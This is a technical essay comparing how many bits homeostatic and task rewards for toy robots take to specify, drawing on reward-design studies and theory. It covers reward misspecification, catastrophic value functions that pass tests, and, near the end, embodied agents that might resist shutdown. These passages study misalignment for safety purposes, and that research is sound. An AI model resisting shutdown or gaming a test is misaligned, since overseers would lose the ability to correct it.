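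Sharing a need can also be misleading when the need is only a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at an instrumental goal, a state useful only for reaching something else. Even a small reward for that state can make staying there forever the best policy under the proxy. For example, the designer of a parcel-delivery robot wants it to hold charge only so that it can make deliveries. If the robot's reward depends only on holding charge at a setpoint, its best policy is to stay at the dock.

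### Small errors that are still catastrophic

Mutual information measures how many bits reach the agent, but not how important they are. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how closely an agent's value function can match the human one and still lead to disaster. They call a value function catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent gets better at optimising that function. This must happen for every starting distribution that covers all states and every method of optimisation.

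In the first model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, there is a catastrophic function that is wrong about only one state. For example, suppose two trains approach a junction with two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which one, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause the crash.

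Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and a catastrophic function could assign the correct value to all but one of them. If the correct values were independent 8-bit numbers, the full list would contain 8,192 bits. Someone who knew that one entry was wrong would need at most 18 bits to correct it, 10 to find it and 8 to replace it. Although the faulty list leads to a crash, it therefore conveys at least 8,174 bits about what people want.

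If people do consider some states perfect, and their values take at least three different levels, the agent has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one bad state. On a floor of 256 cells with 12 perfect ones, a catastrophic function must be wrong about at least 13 cells, or about 5% of the floor.

The second model has a continuous range of states and continuous value functions that reach both 0 and 1. Testers sample states from a probability density and check how often the two functions differ by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can pass any such test, however strict. They construct one by adding a spike at the worst state, so narrow that the testers will rarely sample it. They acknowledge that this function is not very natural.

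These results show that catastrophic functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a prior over the functions training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider a prior that favors simple functions, but note that its probabilities depend on the choice of universal computer, as description length does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to arguments for catastrophe in general. Some misalignment would be unsurprising, but these arguments require a much stronger kind, such as agents that care far too little about whether humans lose control.

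The third model is the most relevant to homeostatic rewards. In this model, human value rises with each of several attributes, and the agent cares about the same attributes but trades them off differently. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to serve many meals and keep customers satisfied. An agent that values both may still spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients to serve as many meals as possible, even though the customers hate the food.

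Cross and colleagues find that the danger depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, some trade-off lowers human value to a given level η or below exactly when the frontier contains a point that people value at η or less.

For the homeostatic robot, the attributes can be how close its charge and temperature stay to their setpoints. The 14-step route through the hot zone is better for charge and the 20-step route around it is better for temperature, so both can lie on the frontier. If the hot route takes the robot above 60 °C, a designer who chose the right variables and setpoints could still fail the target test by giving charge too much weight. The drive formula allows fewer trade-offs than the theorem does, so it may be unable to favour every point on the frontier.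 But if every route on the frontier reaches the dock in time and stays below 60 °C, an error in the weights alone can't make the best route fail.

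## Counting by designer effort

Counting bits measures what a designer passes to the agent, but not the work of deciding what to pass. The homeostatic robot's temperature setpoint takes 8 bits whether its designer copies it from a data sheet or finds it after a month of failed training runs. Someone who calls a reward simple may only mean that it took little effort to get right.

### What to record

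A designer can log effort in hours of work, training runs, revisions to the reward, and preference labels (judgments about which of two runs is better). These units cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. For example, a revision that takes ten seconds to type may need a training run of five minutes or five days. It is therefore safer to report each unit separately than to add them up.

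The log should cover only the choice of reward: the dock's cell, the hot rectangle and the three amounts for the task robot, and the formula, setpoints, weights and exponents for the homeostatic robot. It should leave out time spent on the robot, the floor and the learning algorithm, since both designers need those. The log ends when a reward passes the target test. It includes every reward the designer rejected, because otherwise a designer who succeeded on the fortieth try would look as efficient as one who succeeded on the first.

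Effort depends on the designer as well as the reward. An engineer who has built ten similar robots will probably need fewer tries, and someone who copies a published reward may need only one. A fair comparison therefore needs several designers for each kind of reward.

### Why effort and bits come apart

Each robot's 48 bits of settings allow 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, combinations. If only one of them passes the target test, and a failed run reveals nothing except that it failed, the designer might have to try them all, which would take about 536 million years at one minute per run. If the designer could tune the six 8-bit numbers of the homeostatic reward separately, 6 × 256 = 1,536 runs would be enough. If each run also showed whether a number was too high or too low, the designer would need at most 8 runs per number, or 48 in total. If a data sheet listed all six numbers, the designer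 would not need to search.

If a fraction p of the candidates pass, specifying a passing one takes log₂(1/p) bits, and finding one by random guessing takes 1/p tries on average. A 10-bit choice therefore takes about 1,024 random guesses, but only about 10 tries if each try rules out half of the remaining candidates.

Real designers usually learn more from a run than whether it passed. If the homeostatic robot overheats on its way to the dock, temperature probably needs more weight, and if it stops with a flat battery, charge probably does. But a change to an exponent can undo a change to a weight, so tuning one number at a time may not work. The task robot's hot-cell penalty is much easier to set because most of its possible values work.

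Even a specification of several thousand bits may take its designer almost no time to produce. A language model can write a reward with twenty terms in seconds, though the designer still has to find out whether it works.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies how experts choose rewards. Of 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards for a small world called Hungry Thirsty.

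The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Thirst affects the score only by preventing the agent from eating.

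A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. Most participants were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour, received $40, and could earn another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. They had to train at least three agents and talked through their decisions as they worked.

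The expert participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues checked whether each submitted reward encoded the task by computing the best policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the best possible score. 83% of the rewards passed when the food and water were close together, but only 47% passed when they were as far apart as possible.

This searching was unnecessary. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise is the score itself, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added something else, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. Their effort is therefore an upper bound on the effort the task required, just as the length of a working program is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of its output.

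The study also reported that 68% of participants overfitted, meaning that they tailored their reward to a particular algorithm or its settings. This figure covers the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They called the final choice overfitted if, with any of the three, an earlier reward beat it by a set margin of about 4 steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Because each final choice was compared with every earlier reward under all three algorithms, 68% may overstate the problem.

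In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with ten agents each and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A designer who changes the discount factor may therefore have to repeat most of the search. An effort log is informative only about the algorithm and settings used in that search.

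### A failed reward that was almost homeostatic

The rewards in this study already depended only on the agent's internal condition, because each consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and location played no part. One participant's reward was nearly homeostatic. It gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. Every episode has the same length, so subtracting 1 from each number and doubling the results leaves the best policy unchanged. The numbers become −2.1, −1, −1 and 0, which is almost exactly a penalty on drive that counts hunger and thirst equally.

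Booth and colleagues found that this reward worked with food and water in adjacent corners but failed with them in opposite corners, where the best policy was to stay at the water and remain hungry. By a rough calculation, a trip to the food gains about one point per step of eating and loses about one per thirsty step, compared with staying at the water. When the food is 3 steps away, an average trip brings about 6.6 steps of eating and 3 thirsty steps. When it is 9 steps away, the agent often becomes thirsty before it arrives, and an average trip brings about 3.5 steps of eating and 6.7 thirsty steps. By the same calculation, counting hunger twice as heavily as thirst would make the long trip just worthwhile.

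This designer still had to tune the reward even though it was based on internal needs, because the right weights depended on the distance between food and water. A designer who tested only easy layouts would not have noticed the mistake.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the failures to a habit of rating each state by how good it seems. Most participants (83%) did this, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being both, but an agent that gets a reasonable reward for that state on every step may never leave the water to find food.

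### Asking questions instead of running trials

The 2023 participants wrote their rewards by hand. Since then, some researchers have had language models draft rewards and revise them based on how trained agents behave. Others have tried to replace trial and error with a fixed series of questions. Knox, a co-author of the 2023 study, worked on two of the question-based methods, both from 2026.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, divide reward design into three steps. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For a self-driving car, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both serve the basic objective of minimising cost. The designer then finds a measure for each basic objective, such as the cost of a trip in dollars.

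In the second step, the designer chooses which measurements to put in the reward. The designer draws a graph of what causes what and estimates the effort each measurement requires. A measurement may be left out if the chosen ones cover all its causes, and a standard algorithm finds the set that covers everything the designer cares about with the least effort. For the toy robots, entering the hot zone raises temperature, and temperature causes damage. If the hot zone is the only source of heat, either the robot's position or its temperature can stand in for damage. If mapping the zone takes three hours and fitting a thermometer takes one, the algorithm picks the thermometer, as the homeostatic designer did. If the robot already has a map, using position may take less effort. The method can therefore lead to either kind of reward. The time spent drawing the graph and estimating the effort also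 belongs in the log.

The third step finds the weights by asking which of two imagined outcomes is better, such as a robot that arrives with 10% less charge or one that arrives 4 °C hotter. Each question splits the remaining combinations of weights roughly in half. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions grows in proportion to

n log κ, with κ = nR/ε

where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the initial range and ε is the acceptable error. For three terms, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 300 and n log₂ κ is about 25. The actual number could be several times larger or smaller, because the result leaves out a constant factor.

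The same questions can find some setpoints too. With n = 2 and m = 1 in the drive formula, one variable contributes

w(h* − h)² = wh² − 2wh*h + wh*²

The last term is constant, so only the weights on h² and h matter when comparing runs of equal length. If these weights come out as 1 and −70, the setpoint is 35. This takes two terms per variable instead of one, and the designer still has to choose the exponents another way.

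Shi and Knox give a mathematical bound and driving examples, but no experiment. Their method also assumes that every answer is correct. A wrong answer permanently discards the true weights, and later questions concern only the remaining weights, so no contradiction reveals the mistake. Someone who answers 95% of questions correctly has about a 28% chance of answering 25 without an error.

### Thousands of labels and no training runs

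*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces the other method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), and reports experiments with it. Two copies of a language model, Gemini 3, discuss the task and write a small set of measurable features as code. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, collects a preference for each pair and fits weights to the preferences. It doesn't train an agent or run the environment during this process.

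Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulations to test EARS on setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two true rewards for EARS to recover. EARS received either 1,000 labels that always agreed with the true reward or 2,000 that sometimes didn't. To score a learned reward, they compared its ranking of 500 runs with the true ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. A score of .27 means the rankings agree on the order of about 64% of pairs of runs, and .85 means about 93%.

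The alternative was to ask the language model for a reward directly. The model received either no description of the objectives, a realistic one like a careful person might write, or a very detailed one based on the code of the true reward. The extra detail often didn't help. For the insulin reward that emphasised health, the scores were .16, .27 and .21, but the errors were large enough that these differences are weak evidence of any effect.

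| Score against the true reward | Direct, realistic description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, 2,000 imperfect labels | EARS, language model labels from the realistic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health | .27 | .21 | .74 | .85 |
| Insulin, cost and risk of death | .79 | .84 | .71 | .89 |
| Pandemic, without a penalty for needless tightening | .68 | .58 | .94 | .74 |
| Traffic, average speed | .94 | 1.00 | .90 | .95 |

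The two rewards missing from the table were harder. EARS reached .73 from 2,000 labels on the pandemic reward that penalized needless tightening, but only .32 when a language model supplied the labels from the detailed description. On the traffic reward that also counted safe distances, direct prompting scored .17 with the detailed description and EARS scored .20.

These results suggest that a language model can write a reward quickly without getting the trade-offs right, even after reading a long description. However, the detailed descriptions were incomplete. The one for the insulin health reward mentions a target blood sugar range without giving the numbers. A newer model might also do better than Gemini 3.

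EARS replaces training runs with labels, which can also take a lot of time. At 15 seconds each, a person would need about four hours for 1,000 labels and more than eight for 2,000. In these experiments, the true reward or a language model supplied every preference, rather than a person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can make sense of imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

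The tests with true-reward labels also gave EARS some help. The true reward can score only real runs, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues labeled the imagined ones with a second function, which they fitted on the same 500 runs that they later used to score the results. The tests with language model labels didn't have this problem, and there EARS still beat direct prompting in most cases.

### Effort on the homeostatic side

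Researchers who use homeostatic rewards have also had to try alternatives. A designer can now copy the difference-of-drive formula without effort only because, in 2021, Yoshida and colleagues tested it against other formulas from earlier work and found that it did best. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) also report identifying the most effective reward setting for agents with high-dimensional sensory input and continuous motor control, presumably by trying several.

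In the 2024 nutrition study, Yoshida and colleagues also set penalty coefficients of 0.005 for posture and 0.0005 for motor effort, which they took from a preliminary study. Each coefficient has one significant figure, so it takes only a few bits to write down, but the bit count doesn't measure how many attempts it took to find the value.

The same study also shows how a homeostatic reward could save effort. Yoshida and colleagues used one reward formula for simulated animals with different metabolic rules, so they could spread the work of tuning it over several bodies. But they also had to write those rules, and a log that covered only the reward would leave that out.

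Each attempt may also take longer with a homeostatic reward. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues note that an agent with several needs has a harder exploration problem. After it finds water, for instance, it has to keep drinking there while still searching for food. If this lengthens training, the same number of revisions will take more hours.

None of these studies recorded the effort of tuning both kinds of reward for the same task. The closest comparison is between the two insulin rewards. The health reward penalises the squared deviation of a function of blood sugar, and the penalty is zero at about 139 milligrams per decilitre. That level is effectively a setpoint, although for the patient's body rather than the agent's. The other reward penalises insulin use, dangerously low blood sugar and death, much as a task reward would.

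With 2,000 imperfect labels each, EARS scored .74 on the setpoint-like reward and .71 on the other, so neither was clearly easier to recover. Direct prompting with the realistic description did much worse on the setpoint-like reward, at .27 against .79, perhaps because the model had to guess the setpoint. The comparison covers only one pair of rewards, with three repetitions of each test, and the two rewards specify different behaviour. Both also had the same number of labels, so the results show how good each reward was after equal effort, not how much effort each would need to pass the same test.

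## What counts as part of the specification when the agent has a body

The effective count is 40 bits for each toy robot, but it includes only the numbers in the reward. The homeostatic reward also depends on a battery that runs down and a hot zone that warms the robot. We must either count those facts as part of the specification or take them as given. The accounting boundary separates what we count from what we take as given.

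### The homeostatic robot under four boundaries

If the robot exists only in a simulation, its designer has to specify four rates: how much charge a step uses, how much charge the dock restores, how fast the hot zone heats the robot and how fast the robot cools elsewhere. At 8 bits each, they add 32 bits, bringing the robot's total to 72. The simulation also needs a resting temperature, but the designer can reuse the setpoint T*, which adds no bits. If the simulation must also locate the dock and the hot zone, it needs the same 24 bits that the task reward uses for them, for a total of 96.

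The designer of a real robot doesn't have to write the rates, because the battery and motors determine them. If the robot's data sheet lists both setpoints, the designer can copy them instead of choosing them, which removes 16 bits from the specification and leaves 24 for one weight ratio and two exponents.

| What the count charges to the homeostatic robot | Task robot | Homeostatic robot |
|---|---|---|
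| The numbers in the reward | 40 | 40 |
| The reward and four simulated rates | 40 | 72 |
| The reward, the rates and the simulated dock and hot zone | 40 | 96 |
| The reward on real hardware, with setpoints from a data sheet | 40 | 24 |

The last three rows treat the two robots differently. The target test measures charge and temperature, so simulating it requires the four rates for the task robot too, along with a resting temperature, which the task reward doesn't contain. Counting everything in the simulation for both robots gives 80 bits for the task robot, whose reward already contains the locations, and 96 for the homeostatic robot. If values copied from a data sheet don't count, values copied from a floor plan shouldn't either. A floor plan that shows the dock and the hot zone leaves the task designer with only two amounts to choose, which take 16 bits, compared with 24 for the homeostatic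 designer. But limiting the exponents to four values each, as before, reverses the order by reducing the homeostatic designer's total from 24 bits to 12.

A copied setpoint may also be wrong for the job, for example if the data sheet's ideal temperature is above the robot's resting temperature in this warehouse.

### Dividing the total between body and reward

Kolmogorov complexity has a chain rule for totals of this kind:

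K(body, reward) = K(body) + K(reward | body)

The two sides can differ by a term that grows with the logarithm of the total. The left side can't be much larger than the right because a program can print the body and then use it as input to print the reward, with a few extra bits to mark where the first part ends. Proving that no joint program is much shorter takes a longer counting argument.

The simulated robot follows the same pattern. Its body takes 40 bits to specify, covering four rates and a resting temperature, T*. The reward also uses T*, so once the body is specified, the reward needs only 32 more bits for the charge setpoint, the weight ratio and the exponents. If the designer specifies the reward first, it takes 40 bits, and the four rates add 32. The total is 72 bits in either order, so T* can be counted as part of the body or the reward.

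People who call a homeostatic reward simple usually mean that K(reward | body) is small. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues write that the homeostatic framework lets an agent learn "without relying on an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". They add that someone still has to define the agent's states, its actions and the dynamics of its internal and external states. These statements are compatible because the first concerns the reward given a body and the second includes the body. Yoshida and colleagues also warn that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

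The smaller figure can still be the useful one when a designer writes several rewards for the same simulated body, because the designer specifies the rates only once. Ten rewards at 40 bits each, plus the rates, take 432 bits, or about 43 per reward.

### A lower limit on the body and reward together

If the body is complicated, a short internal reward can induce a complicated reward over external histories. For the toy robot, an external history could list the cells it has visited and how hot each one was.

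Let B be a program that takes an external history and returns the robot's internal readings at each step, starting from a known charge and temperature. Let r be the internal reward, which compares the last two sets of readings. A third program, Q, can then compute the induced reward in three steps:

1. Run B on the history.
2. Take the last two sets of readings.
3. Apply r to them and return the result.

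Q is the same for every body and every reward, so its length is a constant, c. Anyone with a description of B and r can add Q and obtain a program for the induced reward. The shortest such program can't be longer than this one, so

K(induced reward) ≤ K(B, r) + c

Rearranging this shows that the joint complexity of body and reward is at least K(induced reward) − c. By the chain rule, a reward with a very short description given the body can induce a complex reward only if the body contains the remaining bits of the induced reward's description.

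A designer could exploit this by changing the simulated battery so that each of the 256 cells adds or removes its own amount of charge. A table of these amounts takes 2,048 bits at 8 bits each. The drive formula and its 40 bits of numbers stay unchanged, but the robot's preferences among cells now depend on the table. A count of the reward alone would omit the table.

The contents of a history also determine what B has to include. If the history lists how hot each cell was and whether it had a dock, B needs only the four rates, as in the 72-bit count. If it lists only the cells, B must also include a map of the dock and the hot zone, as in the 96-bit count.

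The inequality sets a lower limit on the joint complexity but no upper limit. A simulated body could include a million-bit serial number that never affects charge or temperature, without making the induced reward more complex. The inequality therefore does not establish the conservation claim. That claim also requires a comparison with the task reward, since the task reward and the induced reward may be different functions even if both pass the target test.

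### Giving both designers the same vocabulary

So far, the task designer's reward has used only the robot's position, but a designer who wants the robot charged and undamaged can also use charge and temperature. For example, the reward could give +10 when charge rises, −5 for each step above 60 °C, and −0.1 for every step. Charge rises only at the dock, and the episode ends when it does. With the overall scale removed, the amounts take 16 bits and the temperature limit takes 8. The total of 24 bits equals the homeostatic robot's total with a data sheet. If the data sheet lists the 60 °C limit, the task reward takes only 16 bits. This reward would still have to pass the target test.

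A task designer who can use every variable and operation available to the homeostatic designer can write the same formula, so the task designer's shortest reward can't be longer than the shortest homeostatic reward. One can reasonably say that a drive formula isn't a task reward, whoever writes it, but then the homeostatic specification is shorter only because the rules stop the task designer from mentioning the battery.

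If only the homeostatic designer can refer to the body, the difference in length comes from the language, as it did when built-in drive commands reduced the homeostatic reward to 72 bits in the rigged version of Python. A sensor reading such as "charge" is a short name for something that would take many bits to describe from outside, since the battery's level depends on everywhere the robot has been. A body can make such short names available, and both the task designer and the homeostatic designer can use them.

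### What to treat as given

One argument for leaving the body out of the count is that evolution or physics has already supplied it. Evolution tuned animals' setpoints long before anyone used them in a model, and a battery runs down without anyone specifying how. The argument is persuasive for a real battery, since nobody needs to describe its chemistry to use it. It is weaker for setpoints, because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, and copying them saves a designer work only if they also suit the job.

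A robot also needs a body to act at all, whatever its reward. The task robot couldn't move without a battery either, so it makes little sense to count the battery as part of only one reward's specification. By the same reasoning, anything the designer adds only for the reward should count. For example, a thermometer counts if the designer fits it so that the reward can measure temperature, but not if it is already there to protect the motors.

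The opposing argument is that someone chose the setpoints for this purpose. A battery works at either 80% or 100% charge, so even with real hardware, a designer has to decide which level the robot should hold.

Combining these arguments gives a rule that a component counts as part of the reward's specification if the designer would have left it out without the reward. The rule therefore counts the setpoints but not the battery. It also excludes a simulated battery if the target test measures that battery's charge. However, the rule can count shared parts twice. If a thermometer is justified only by the reward and motor protection together, the rule counts its full complexity toward each.

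### What could determine the drive function

The exponents and weights are harder to treat as given, because nothing in a battery or a thermometer seems to determine them. Morville, Friston and colleagues argued in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (January 2018) that existing applications of control theory and reinforcement learning to homeostasis rest on implausible assumptions, including "unprincipled drive functions", circular definitions and a failure to allow for changing environments. In terms of the chain rule, a drive is unprincipled if K(reward | body) still includes numbers that somebody had to make up.

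Their alternative is active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to keep its observations close to those it expects. Keramati and Gutkin had already suggested a related reading of their own formula, in which the drive is the surprise of an internal state, the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose a healthy robot's charge and temperature vary independently around their averages and follow bell curves. The surprise is then

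(c − c*)² / (2σ_c²) + (T − T*)² / (2σ_T²) + a constant

where σ_c and σ_T are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each variable usually ranges. This is the weighted drive with n = 2 and m = 1, and the weights now follow from the standard deviations. If charge has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and temperature one of 5 °C, the weights are 0.005 and 0.02, so a squared degree counts four times as much as a squared percentage point.

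This drive needs only two setpoints and the ratio of the standard deviations, which take 24 bits instead of 40. But someone still has to choose the bell curve, and an unbuilt robot has no record of healthy states to measure. The drive also no longer reproduces a finding that Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain, that thirst lowers the value of food, because the two variables contribute separately when m = 1.

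Two of the 2018 critics later took a milder view. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019), in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, show that simple constraints on the drive function can account for predictive control, satiety, risk aversion and competition between needs. They still describe several challenges, which they think survival constraints and active inference could avoid. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the three also argued that the drive's properties are compatible with curves that relate an animal's condition to its chance of survival. A robot designer could measure such a curve by recording how often robots fail at different temperatures and charge levels. The designer would then have fewer numbers to choose, but many robots might be damaged in collecting the data.

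### Setpoints and settling points

Some researchers doubt that bodies have setpoints. A settling point is a level at which a system comes to rest because its gains and losses balance, even though the system doesn't store that level as a target. Suppose that at each step a robot's motors warm it by 2 °C and it loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and that of the surrounding air. In air at 15 °C, it settles at 35 °C, where it loses as much heat as it gains, even though nobody specified that temperature.

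Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, uses hunger as an example. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus become more active in response to a hormone from an empty stomach and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from fat cells. These neurons affect hunger, pain tolerance and how much heat the body produces. Byrnes considers this feedback control, but doesn't find a clear setpoint or a part that compares the current state with one. In a July 2026 note, he pointed readers to the literature on settling points.

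Speakman and Hall's *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* lists seven models of what the body regulates. The set-point model has a single reference level of fat, while the dynamic equilibrium model treats the apparent regulation around a reference point as an illusion. In the dual intervention point model, the body responds strongly only when weight leaves a range. Pennington Biomedical (2026) describes the set-point and dual-intervention models as the two main theories and reports that its researchers want further studies of them.

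When reviewers questioned setpoints, Keramati and Gutkin answered that the choice between a setpoint and a settling point is a matter of viewpoint. Any regulatory system, they wrote, can be described either way, and the stable equilibrium of one description is the setpoint of the other. The two descriptions are equivalent only while conditions stay the same. If the air warms to 20 °C, the robot above settles at 40 °C, but a setpoint of 35 °C does not change. Keeping them equivalent would require changing the setpoint whenever the air temperature changed.

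The difference also affects how many bits the reward takes to specify. If T* is just the settling point, anyone who knows the body and the air temperature can calculate it, so it adds almost nothing to K(reward | body). With dual intervention points, each variable needs two numbers instead of one setpoint, which would raise the homeostatic robot's reward from 40 bits to 56.

Settling points can't replace every setpoint, though. A battery left alone settles at empty. Holding it at 80% requires the robot to recharge, and the robot needs some target or limit that triggers recharging.

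### What a body saves a controller

In a related problem, researchers have measured how much a robot's body can reduce the size of its controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, cite the extreme example of a purely mechanical walker that goes down a slope with no active control. Its legs and gravity produce all the motion, so its controller takes no bits.

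In an agent with a body, many policies produce the same behaviour. A robot's knee can move only a short distance in one time step, whatever the controller commands, and sensors respond the same way to many different situations. The controller therefore needs to be able to represent only one policy for each behaviour that the body can produce.

Montúfar and colleagues worked this out for a type of neural network in which the inputs and outputs connect through a layer of hidden units. They proved that the network can produce every possible behaviour in a given set of situations if its number of hidden units is at least

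|S| + d − 1

Here |S| is the number of different sensor readings that occur in those situations, and d, the embodied behaviour dimension, is the number of independent ways that changing the policy can change the behaviour.

Montúfar and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot. It had 12 sensors and 12 motors with 16 levels each, which gave the network 48 binary inputs and 48 binary outputs. A network that could represent every policy would need at least about 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. But when the robot walked with a standard gait, 63 combinations of sensor readings made up 80% of the recorded data. They estimated d as 3, so the formula gave 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units, or 6,353 weights and biases.

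They then trained 100 networks of every size from 1 to 100 hidden units and ran each one ten times. The original gait covered 20.6 metres in 30 seconds, and the best networks came close to this distance at around 65 hidden units. They concluded that the estimate was fairly tight.

Much of the reduction comes from asking for one gait rather than from the body. That gait involves only 63 of about 281 trillion possible sensor readings. The estimate of d also used data from that gait, so the estimate may be low partly because the gait uses few commands. But the set of possible policies for these 63 readings alone has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ dimensions, so the reduction would still be enormous if the true d were several times the estimate of 3.

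*An informational perspective on how the embodiment can relieve cognitive burden* takes a similar approach with Shannon information. It combines information theory with reinforcement learning to measure how the link between an agent's actions and its environment can reduce the information the agent has to process for a task.

Neither result shows that a homeostatic reward takes fewer bits to specify than a task reward. Montúfar and colleagues treat the body as fixed and don't count it, so their 65 hidden units are comparable to K(reward | body), not the joint total. They also measure the controller, which can be large even when the reward is small. For example, each toy robot's reward takes 40 bits, but a full table of moves for the homeostatic robot is 10,000 times as long as one for the task robot.

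A similar theory for rewards might be possible. A body makes some transitions impossible, and rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, so a designer has fewer distinctions to specify. But this would shorten the specification of a task reward as well as that of a homeostatic one.

### What a proposal for embodied agents has to specify

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose giving artificial agents more of the vulnerability of living things. In their framework, an agent's sensors, motors and policy are part of the environment, so events can damage them. The agent also drifts towards terminal states, in which it can no longer act or recover, unless it works to avoid them. They argue that these conditions require a homeostatic drive, and that over long periods such an agent should try to maximise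 its empowerment, roughly how much its actions influence its future. On their account, the agent would come to care about itself and others because of the conditions it lives under and "not as an externally imposed value".

Empowerment could make the written reward very short. For the toy robot, it would replace the setpoints, weights and exponents with two limits (an empty battery and a maximum temperature) and a time horizon for measuring influence, which take 24 bits in total at 8 bits each. If a real robot stops at both limits anyway, the designer has to choose only the horizon, which takes 8 bits. These counts exclude the code for calculating empowerment, which needs a model of what the robot's actions do and would be much longer than the drive formula.

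The horizon still matters because, as Christov-Moore and colleagues note, short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. If the dock is 20 steps away and the robot looks only 5 steps ahead, an almost empty battery won't affect its calculation until it is too late to reach the dock.

In a simulation, someone also has to program the agent's vulnerability. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to do this for five parts of an agent: its sensors, motors, policy, world model and shared resources such as energy. Sensors can lose precision as damage accumulates, motors can weaken, and computation can use energy or generate heat. If each part had one mechanism with one 8-bit rate, the five rates would take 40 bits, as many as the whole homeostatic reward. A real robot would undergo much of this wear without anyone specifying it.

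Defining a terminal state also involves choices. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that experimenters often designate these states arbitrarily in existing simulations. Under their own definition, a state can be terminal for an agent even if someone outside could restore the agent, so being switched off may count. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown. A designer who wants to be able to switch the robot off may therefore have to write an exception that the robot's body can't supply.

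Care for others also has to be specified, at least in the evidence Christov-Moore and colleagues cite. The experiment they describe as most relevant to their account is Yoshida and Man's, in which agents shared food only after the designers had added the partner's drive to the agent's own. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an agent that maximises the variety of its possible future actions and states. It gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around more, although its objective did not include helping. This happened when the agent's representation of the world included the pet's states. Including them is a yes-or-no choice, which takes 1 bit, compared with 8 bits for a weight on a partner's drive.

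## Whether the conservation claim can be tested

The claim that a body and setpoints only move specification complexity elsewhere may be meant as an accounting rule, a theorem or a prediction, and only the prediction needs an experiment.

The conservation claim can't fail if its defenders may count any earlier choice as part of the specification, because they can always find one to make up a shortfall. Suppose a homeostatic designer copies both setpoints from a data sheet and has 24 bits left to choose, while the task designer has 40. A defender can attribute the missing 16 bits to the engineer who wrote the data sheet, to the chemist whose tests the engineer relied on, or, for an animal, to evolution. Physicists once saved the conservation of energy in a similar way, when Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle carried off the energy missing from certain radioactive decays.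 But that particle, the neutrino, had other effects, and experimenters detected it in 1956. Unless someone can also measure the missing bits independently, the conservation claim only defines what counts as specification.

The theorem is the lower limit from the induced reward: body and reward together can't be much simpler than the reward they produce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a related result about passing a test. With a robot's body B in place of their language model, it becomes

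C(T) ≤ C(T | B) + K(B) + c

where C(T) is the length of the shortest specification that passes the target test T, and C(T | B) is the shortest length when the designer gets the body free. To prove it, write out the body and put it in front of the shortest reward that uses it. The learning algorithm also has to see the body's readings, or the reward would seem to change at random between visits to the same cell. C(T | B) can't exceed C(T) either, because a designer can ignore a free body. A body therefore saves between zero and K(B) + c bits. If an experiment seemed to show a larger saving, someone would have made a mistake in the counting.

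If the conservation claim is true, all designs that pass the same target test have the same total description length. This would require the body to save exactly as many bits as its own description takes, but the theorem also allows any smaller saving, including none.

### Comparing the shortest designs

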